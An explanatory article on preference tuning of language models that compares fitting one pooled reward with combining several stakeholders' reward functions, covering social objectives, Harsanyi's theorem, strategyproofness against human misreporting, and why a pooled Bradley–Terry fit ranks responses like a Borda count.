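# Combining Many People's Reward Functions versus Optimizing a Single Reward in Preference Tuning

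## How preference tuning works with one reward, and what changes with many

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers collect judgments about which of its responses people prefer, then adjust the model to produce more responses like those. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process, which also includes instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly handles style and hard-to-quantify preferences, for which there is no answer key.

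A reward function gives each response to a prompt a number for how good it is. The standard method fits a single reward function to everyone's judgments, even though people often disagree about which responses are good. A developer who wants to account for this disagreement has to combine several reward functions into one training objective. People who know that a developer will weigh their answers against other people's may do better by exaggerating than by answering honestly.

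### The standard pipeline

RLHF starts from comparisons. A developer has the model write two responses to a prompt and asks a labeler which is better. Labelers often answer on a graded scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT largely followed. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

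Turning choices into rewards takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

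The developer next trains a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each prompt and response. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collected comparisons. The loss is low when chosen responses score well above rejected ones, and it grows quickly when the reward model is confidently wrong. Minimizing it amounts to finding the rewards under which the observed choices were most probable.

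With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model itself. In this context the language model is called a policy, written $\pi$, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

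The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like the ones it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

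This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange the objective for a single prompt. It equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which no choice of policy can affect, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

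Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the tuned policy produces A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 88%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ B all but disappears. A small lead in reward can therefore become near-certainty in behavior, which matters a good deal when the lead came from a close disagreement among people. (Some authors write the penalty weight as $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, do so.)

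Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution to write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels out of every comparison, so the developer can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the policy to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.

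### Four settings that share these formulas

The formulas do not specify whose reward $r$ is. At least four different situations lead to much the same mathematics, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

The simplest case has one stakeholder, meaning one person or group that cares how the final model behaves. For example, a novelist might tune a writing assistant using only their own comparisons. The novelist's answers may be inconsistent from day to day, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for, but there is still only one reward to recover.

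Large developers usually have many labelers and treat their answers as noisy measurements of one shared reward. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer what the user who wrote each prompt had wanted. Under this approach, a labeler's own taste is irrelevant. If two labelers disagree, at least one has misjudged the user, and adding labelers improves the estimate. The developer then fits a single reward model, called a pooled reward, to everyone's comparisons without regard to who gave them.

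The InstructGPT data provide a partial test of this assumption. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high, though it leaves more than a quarter of comparisons in dispute. They also split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, which is decent evidence that these labelers had similar standards. But the people producing the training data had passed a screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how far the wider public agrees. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

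According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the human preference data behind the most popular models, and many teams new to the field use another AI model's judgments instead. Neither kind of labeler is necessarily a stakeholder. For example, a contractor who compares answers about tax law may never use the finished model.

When there are several stakeholders and the developer keeps their rewards separate, each stakeholder $i$ has a reward function $r_i$. Disagreement between $r_1$ and $r_2$ reflects a real difference between the people, so more data will not remove it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of tuning a single model, such as hospitals in one city with different specialties, or departments of one company. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*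 (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who are themselves stakeholders. Its method requires knowing which labeler gave which answer, information that pooling discards.

Keeping people's rewards separate can change which response wins, even when everyone is honest. For example, three people compare responses A and B. Ana's reward is 4 points higher for A, while Ben's and Carla's are each 1.5 points higher for B. If the developer averages the three rewards, A is ahead by a third of a point. If the developer instead pools an equal number of comparisons from each person, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Ana chooses A 98% of the time and that Ben and Carla each choose it 18% of the time. A then wins only 45% of all comparisons, and the pooled reward puts B ahead by about 0.2. Pooling is therefore also a way of settling the disagreement, and in the idealized case it ranks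 responses as the Borda count, a voting rule, would. Halpern and colleagues trace this result back through several rediscoveries.

The last setting has several reward functions but only one party. A designer who wants a model to be helpful, harmless and honest trains a separate reward model for each quality and decides how much each should count. This can look exactly like the case of the hospitals, and methods for "multi-objective" RLHF apply to both. *Aggregation*, a chapter of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, points out that a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, in which case the designer cannot decide about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict, and put helpfulness first during training but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

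But if the people who score harmlessness have no stake in the result, they gain nothing from a higher weight on it and have no reason to shade their scores to get one. If the trade-off comes out badly, the designer can simply change the weights. Suppose instead that a company's legal department provides the harmlessness comparisons and its sales department provides the helpfulness comparisons, and each cares how the model turns out. The formula is the same, but the company now has two stakeholders, each with a reason to shade its comparisons.

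### The objective with several stakeholders

Write $\hat r_i$ for the reward function that stakeholder $i$ reports, and $\hat U_i(\pi)$ for the average value of $\hat r_i$ over the responses that policy $\pi$ produces. The single-reward objective and its counterpart for $n$ stakeholders are then

$$\text{one reward:}\quad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

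$$\text{many rewards:}\quad \max_\pi\; F\big(\hat U_1(\pi),\dots,\hat U_n(\pi);\; w_1,\dots,w_n\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the KL term is again an average over prompts. The penalty is the same in both lines. Everything inside $F$ is new.

A set of rewards replaces the single reward. Weights $w_i$ set how much each stakeholder counts, and a function $F$ combines $n$ levels of satisfaction into one number, the social objective. Sun and colleagues set the weight to the number of people in a group, while Kleine Buening and colleagues give each of their $k$ labelers an equal weight of $1/k$. Both papers add up the weighted rewards. Other choices are possible, such as maximizing the reward of whoever fares worst, and a developer cannot determine which to use from comparison data, however much is available.

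For a weighted sum the exact solution carries over with hardly a change:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\hat r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

This is the single-reward solution with $\sum_i w_i \hat r_i$ in place of $r$. Once the developer has set the weights and collected the reports, the training algorithm can run as it would with one reward and one stakeholder. The difficulties arise earlier, in choosing $F$ and the weights and in the reports.

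The remaining new element is that stakeholders report their rewards, which the hat on $\hat r_i$ indicates. The developer never sees $r_i$, only what stakeholder $i$ submits, and stakeholder $i$ knows that the result will affect them. With one stakeholder, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which moves the policy further from the reference model in the same direction. With several, doubling one stakeholder's reported rewards has the same effect as doubling that stakeholder's weight, which moves the policy toward that stakeholder at the others' expense. Sun and colleagues prevent this inflation by requiring every reported reward function to be non-negative and to have the same total, or the same maximum. Stakeholders can still choose the shape of the function they report. In Sun and colleagues' model, the size of each group is also private information, so a group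 can overstate that too.

### Misreporting and strategyproofness

An aggregation rule $A$ takes all the reports, which are comparisons or rewards, and returns a policy, a set of probabilities over responses. It is similar to a social choice function in voting theory, which takes every voter's ranking of the alternatives and picks a winner.

Let $U_i(\pi)$, without the hat, be the average reward of policy $\pi$ according to stakeholder $i$'s real reward function $r_i$. A misreport is a report $\hat r_i$ that differs from $r_i$ and that stakeholder $i$ makes in order to raise $U_i$. The rule $A$ is strategyproof if, for every stakeholder $i$, every real reward $r_i$, every alternative report $\hat r_i$, and every combination of reports $\hat r_{-i}$ from the other stakeholders,

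$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i\big(A(r_i,\,\hat r_{-i})\big)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_i\big(A(\hat r_i,\,\hat r_{-i})\big)\big].$$

The left side is what stakeholder $i$ gets from reporting honestly, and the right side is what the same stakeholder gets from some other report. Both sides measure the outcome by the stakeholder's real reward, because lying about one's preferences does not change them. The others' reports are the same on both sides and can be anything, honest or not, so a stakeholder facing a strategyproof rule does not need to guess what anyone else will do. Economists call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC). The inequality is weak, so a lie may leave the liar just as well off as honesty would, but never better off.

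The expectation is included because labelers usually report their rewards through noisy comparisons. In the setup of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the developer fixes in advance the pairs that each labeler will judge. Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the labeler's real reward if the labeler is honest and some other reward if the labeler is strategic. An honest labeler can therefore contradict their own reward by chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered letting labelers flip individual answers after the fact, but decided against it because a labeler who corrects an unlucky answer would be hard to tell from one who manipulates the result.

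Exact strategyproofness is a lot to ask, and a weaker version is often good enough. A rule is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof, or approximately strategyproof, if the inequality holds after subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the right side:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i\big(A(r_i,\,\hat r_{-i})\big)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_i\big(A(\hat r_i,\,\hat r_{-i})\big)\big] - \varepsilon.$$

A stakeholder may now gain by misreporting, but never by more than $\varepsilon$, measured in their own units of reward. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the effort of working out a good lie, most people will presumably not try.

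When the developer charges stakeholders for taking part, as in the mechanisms of Sun and colleagues, each side of the inequality becomes the stakeholder's reward minus the payment. Their definition also covers group size, so a group must have no reason to lie about its preferences, its size, or both.

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. A developer could ignore every report and ship the reference model, and this rule would be strategyproof but useless. Strategyproofness is worth having only in a rule that also does reasonably well on the social objective, and achieving both is much harder.

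Preference tuning can fail even with a single stakeholder. For example, there may be too few comparisons, or the policy may drift toward strange responses that the reward model overrates. These problems can also occur with more stakeholders. What new problems can arise when several stakeholders each keep their own reward?

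## Choosing a social objective

The choice of social objective matters even when everyone reports honestly. We assume for now that they do, and that the developer knows every stakeholder's average reward $U_i(\pi)$.

Suppose a medical question has three possible responses. A is short and blunt, C is long and cautious, and B is in between. Group 1, with 60% of the people, likes blunt answers, and Group 2, with 40%, likes cautious ones. The table gives each group's reward for each response and the response's score under three rules.

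| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Weighted sum | Worst-off | Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

### Sums, minimums, products and floors

The weighted sum, or utilitarian objective, is $\sum_i w_i U_i$. It maximizes total reward, regardless of who receives it. When each group is weighted by its share of the population, A wins, and group 2 gets its least favorite response. Switching to B would raise the reward of each member of group 2 by 0.5 and lower that of each member of group 1 by only 0.4, but group 2 is too small for this to change the result. If the groups disagree in the same way on thousands of prompts, group 2 can lose on all of them. A's lead over B is only 0.04, but with a weak enough KL penalty the tuned model still produces A almost every time.

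A developer who finds this unfair can instead maximize $\min_i U_i$, the reward of whoever fares worst. This egalitarian, or max-min, rule selects B, because A and C each leave one group with nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models as MaxMin-RLHF. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general approach, which estimates each labeler's reward function and then combines these functions with a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory.

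The max-min rule protects small groups because it ignores group size. For the same reason, one person who is hard to please can make everyone else much worse off. Suppose 99 people value response X at 1 and response Y at 0.2, while one person values X at 0.10 and Y at 0.11. The rule selects Y, so 99 people lose 0.8 each and one gains 0.01.

The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, is less extreme. The developer multiplies the rewards instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents, giving $\prod_i U_i^{w_i}$. If anyone's reward is zero, so is the product, so the rule selects B in the medical example. But it selects X over Y because it compares proportional changes, and moving to Y would raise one person's reward by 10% while cutting everyone else's by 80%. The Nash product can give little weight to large gains for people who already do fairly well. With equal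 weights, raising one person from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for more than raising another from 0.5 to 0.9.

Another option is to keep the weighted sum but guarantee each stakeholder a minimum, called a welfare floor:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i U_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_i(\pi) \ge b_i \ \text{for every } i.$$

Suppose the floor is 0.4 for both groups. B is the only single response that meets it, but a policy can mix responses. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best mixture is B 80% of the time and A 20%. Group 2 then gets exactly 0.4, and the weighted sum is 0.568, compared with 0.60 without the floor.

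In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that a floor works like a change of weights, assuming that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. Stakeholders who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight, and everyone else keeps the weight they had. In the medical example, group 2's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.48, at which point A and B tie and the developer can mix them. The extra 0.08 is also the rate at which the weighted sum falls as group 2's floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.008. Once group 2's floor is above 0.5, the sum falls four times as fast, because the model has to start producing C. If both groups' floors are above about 0.55, no policy can meet them.

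Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a looser guarantee called public spirit. It allows a person to end up worse off than under a reference model, but only if society gains enough to justify the loss.

### Comparing rewards across people

Multiplying group 2's rewards by three gives 0, 1.5 and 3 for A, B and C. Its members still rank the responses in the same order and still place B halfway between A and C, but the weighted sums become 0.60, 0.96 and 1.20, so C wins.

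Comparisons alone can't tell a developer which set of numbers is right. To see why, add a parameter $k_i$ to the Bradley–Terry model for how consistently person $i$ answers:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(k_i\,[r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2)]\big).$$

A person's choices depend only on the product of their consistency and the reward difference. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and labeler reliability together, similarly notes that multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing every reliability by it leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. In that work all labelers share one reward function, so rescaling it to a standard size resolves the ambiguity. When each stakeholder has a separate reward function, the ambiguity in scale arises separately for each person.

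Suppose Dana chooses C over A 95% of the time and Eli does so 73% of the time. The standard model, which sets $k_i = 1$ for everyone, gives Dana a reward gap of 3 and Eli a gap of 1. Dana may care three times as much, or they may care equally and Eli was tired or found the responses hard to tell apart. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases, and a weighted sum gives Dana three times the influence. Decisive labelers therefore count for more than hesitant ones, whether or not they have more at stake.

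Giving consistent annotators more influence makes sense when all annotators are trying to measure the same thing. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that deliberately do this by estimating each annotator's precision, since an unreliable annotator's answers are close to random. Weighting people by consistency is much harder to justify when they are stakeholders with different preferences.

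Asking for ratings instead of comparisons doesn't solve this problem. According to *PEBS* (2026), some annotators use only part of a 0–100 scale, others use all of it, and their baselines differ. A reward model fitted to the pooled ratings matches an average rater who may not resemble any real annotator.

The Nash product avoids the problem of units. Tripling group 2's rewards multiplies every response's score by the same factor, so B still wins. However, the Nash product depends on where zero is, and Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 10 to everyone's rewards changes nobody's choice probabilities, but it makes A the winner. A developer could reasonably set zero at the reward each person gets from the reference model, but this is still a judgment call.

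The max-min rule depends on both the units and the zero points of the groups' rewards. With the original numbers, the max-min policy produces B 91% of the time and C 9%. Tripling group 2's rewards makes group 1 the worse-off group under B, and the policy shifts to roughly half A and half B. Scaling up group 2's rewards therefore hurts that group under max-min, whereas it helps under the weighted sum, and this difference matters once people can misreport their rewards.

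Developers usually deal with units by normalizing, or rescaling each person's rewards to a common standard. One method sets everyone's worst response to 0 and best to 1. This undoes the tripling and makes A the winner again, but it also gives someone who barely cares about the answer as much influence as someone whose health depends on it. Sun and colleagues' requirement that everyone's rewards have the same total gives picky people more influence over any one response. Someone who likes only one response out of ten can put the whole total on it, while someone equally happy with five has to divide it among them.

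Zero–one scaling can also make the result depend on a response that nobody wants. Suppose the developer adds a response D, which group 2 values at 0 and group 1 rates as far below C as C is below A. Rescaling turns group 1's rewards for A, B and C into 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The weighted sums become 0.60, 0.68 and 0.70, so C wins, although no one has changed their mind about A, B or C. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, so which response counts as the worst depends on which ones the developer happened to include.

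Some economists think people's welfare is comparable after all. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons using Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If each increment counts equally, everyone's happiness has the same unit. Bradley–Terry rewards have a somewhat similar unit, because a gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to the same probability of choosing the higher-reward one for everyone. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out an awkward consequence of counting increments: a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement in circumstances.

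### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies naturally to language models. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite it to justify considering only weighted sums, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify adding up users' utilities.

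The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and doesn't go in circles (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of some other lottery into both options never reverses a preference (independence). Finally, no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be offset (continuity). It follows that each outcome has a utility for that person, who prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility.
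- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. In preference tuning, "society" is the developer, or whoever ranks the possible policies.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. This is called Pareto indifference. It prevents the developer from favoring one policy over another for reasons that matter to none of the stakeholders.

From these premises it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference:

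$$U_{\text{soc}}(\pi) = \sum_i a_i U_i(\pi) + c.$$

Pareto indifference alone allows some weights to be zero or negative. Making them all positive requires the stronger premise that society prefers any change that benefits someone and hurts no one.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people, Ann and Bob, that shows where the addition comes from. Measure each person's utility from 0 to 1, and write $V(a,b)$ for society's utility when Ann has $a$ and Bob has $b$, with $V(0,0)=0$. Now compare two coin flips. In a shared flip, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, and tails gives them both 0. In a split flip, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob $b$. Ann has a 50% chance of $a$ in both flips, and Bob has a 50% chance of $b$, so neither has a preference between them. By Pareto indifference, society has none either. Since society evaluates lotteries by their average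 utility,

$$\tfrac12 V(a,b) + \tfrac12 V(0,0) = \tfrac12 V(a,0) + \tfrac12 V(0,b),$$

which means that $V(a,b) = V(a,0) + V(0,b)$. The same premises imply that $V(a,0) = a\,V(1,0)$, because Ann is indifferent between a sure $a$ and a probability $a$ of getting 1, and Bob gets 0 in either case. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so

$$V(a,b) = a\,V(1,0) + b\,V(0,1).$$

This proof assumes that every combination of outcomes for Ann and Bob is possible. The assumption often fails for a shared model, as it does here because none of the three medical responses is worth 1 to both groups. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without it, but the weights may not be unique. Harsanyi relied on the assumption without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) identifies a mistake in the original proof and provides a self-contained replacement. Real people's preferences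 will satisfy the premises only roughly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that society's utility is still approximately a weighted sum when the premises nearly hold.

The theorem does not determine the weights, which in the proof are $V(1,0)$ and $V(0,1)$. In the medical example, $V(1,0)$ is the value society puts on response A, which is best for group 1 and worst for group 2, and $V(0,1)$ is the value it puts on C. To find the weights, the developer must first decide how A compares with C, which is what the two groups disagree about. After that decision, the theorem fixes the value of B.

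Further axioms can narrow down the weights. The version of Harsanyi's theorem in *The Sign Estimator* requires society to treat users symmetrically and yields an unweighted sum, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* also derives equal weights. But equal weights are meaningful only once everyone's utility has a scale, so the developer still has to normalize the utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that the theorem doesn't require comparing people at all if the weights themselves have units. On this view, the weights resemble prices, which let a shopper add up apples and milk in dollars, but someone still has to choose them.

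Critics have also questioned each of the premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to imposing independence on society's preferences. If society considers A and C equally good, independence implies that flipping a coin between them is no better than choosing A. Yet many people would consider the coin flip fairer, because it gives both groups a chance. The max-min rule also ranks the coin flip higher, scoring it 0.5 while A and C each score 0. A developer who applies max-min to policies is therefore rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises.

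Greaves describes two objections to the Pareto premise. People who value equality for its own sake may prefer the shared flip to the split flip when $a = b$, because the shared flip then always leaves Ann and Bob equal. Others argue that people are authorities on their own tastes but not on facts. This seems a serious concern for preference tuning, where labelers might all prefer a response because they wrongly believe it is accurate.

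The longest-running dispute is over whether the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem measure well-being. Amartya Sen objected that they describe choices between lotteries and may not measure it. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with 0, although total well-being is the same. Maximizing total utility therefore gives priority to the worse off, unlike classical utilitarianism. According to Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), the objection rests on the claim that expected utility theory only ranks outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion requires a measure of how far apart they are. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so the dispute is largely about words.

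The Bradley–Terry model used in preference tuning measures utility differently from Harsanyi's theorem. In Harsanyi's theorem, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C if a person is indifferent between B and a coin flip between A and C. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is halfway if the person chooses A over B exactly as often as B over C. A person can meet one condition without meeting the other, so citing Harsanyi to justify adding up fitted rewards requires assuming that the two measures agree.

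Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, in which he imagined someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society. He thought such a person would maximize average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for a rule that favors the worst-off. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have asked how anyone could know that all rational people would accept either principle.

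### Who loses under the plain sum

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these objectives on Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 choices between language-model responses by more than 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses and fitted a separate reward function for each, using 15 features of the text. They then calculated how each annotator would fare under models with different objectives. An annotator's welfare is zero if the model does only as well for them as choosing at random between the two responses, and negative if it does worse.

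Some annotators have negative welfare under the plain utilitarian sum, under pooled RLHF, and under a strategyproof rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested. These are the annotators whose preferences conflict with the model's choices, especially on the comparisons they care about most. Such conflicts are common in the Community Alignment dataset, where annotators often want opposite things. In two other datasets, on kidney allocation and food donation, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed in how much they cared.

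A welfare floor, by definition, removes the harm below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried three floors and found that mean welfare fell further as the floor rose toward zero. The loss came from protecting a few annotators who would otherwise have been below the floor. Removing one of them from the data lets the model move back toward the utilitarian optimum, which benefits everyone else. The pattern was similar when each annotator had a personal floor, which allowed their welfare to fall below zero by at most 5% of the most they could gain from any model.

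It is harder to identify which people make a floor require large sacrifices from others. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's answers in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation helps or hurts every other person. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, so a developer should be wary of using such estimates to single out individuals.

A floor of zero is always achievable, because a model that chooses at random gives everyone exactly zero. Tripling someone's rewards doesn't change whether they are above or below zero, so the guarantee doesn't require comparing different people's rewards, though the sum that the developer maximizes still does. But doing no worse than a coin flip is a low bar, and a developer might reasonably measure from the reference model instead.

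Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors and weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They add that pooled RLHF already distributes harm across people, with weights that depend on who happens to be in the labeling pool.

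## The voting rule hidden in a pooled reward

A developer who fits a pooled reward doesn't choose a social objective or set any weights, but in the idealized case ends up using the Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

### Why the fit is a Borda count

Fix a prompt, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population's comparisons between responses $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. The Borda score of $y$ is

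$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where a response compared with itself counts as half a win.

Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from $D$, collects unlimited comparisons, and can give every response any reward at all. The theorem is that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards then satisfy

$$r(y) > r(y') \iff B(y) > B(y').$$

The proof is short. With unlimited data, the loss for this prompt is

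$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

At the minimum, a small change to any one reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $P(z\succ y) = 1-P(y\succ z)$, so the terms that involve $y$ combine into

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big] = 0.$$

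It follows that $B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))]$. The left side is how often $y$ wins, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts it will win. Define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, a response with a higher reward has a higher Borda score.

The proof makes no assumption about how individuals answer. They can choose at random or follow a fixed ranking, because the result depends only on the population's win rates.

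The middle step, matching predicted to actual win rates, is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues find it in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did so again in 1957. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and coauthors stated something close to the full theorem in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a version for RLHF. They treat the labeler's identity as one kind of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but is not given to the reward model. Their version assumes that all pairs are equally likely and adds a small penalty on large rewards so that the loss always has a minimum.

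### A majority favorite that loses

Suppose 60% of labelers rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Everyone answers according to their ranking, and the developer asks about each pair equally often.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

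(The scores leave out comparisons of a response with itself, which doesn't change the order when all responses are equally common.)

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to B and ranks A first. Solving the first-order conditions puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's, and A's about 1.24 above C's. The fitted model therefore predicts that B is preferred to A 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. B's reward is high because everyone prefers B to C, and a single number per response can't also reproduce the majority's preference for A over B. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned model produces B about 95% of the time.

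Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't measure. Suppose we could measure everyone's utility on a shared scale from 0 to 1. In one population, the 60% group values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, while the 40% group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B's average utility is 0.94 and A's is 0.60, so B is a very good compromise. In another population, the 60% group's values are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 40% group's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9. Here A averages 0.92 and B 0.46, and choosing B over A lowers the majority's utility by 0.9 while raising the minority's by only 0.2. The rankings are identical in both populations, so the Borda scores are too.

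The Borda count generally favors responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that this rewards blandness.

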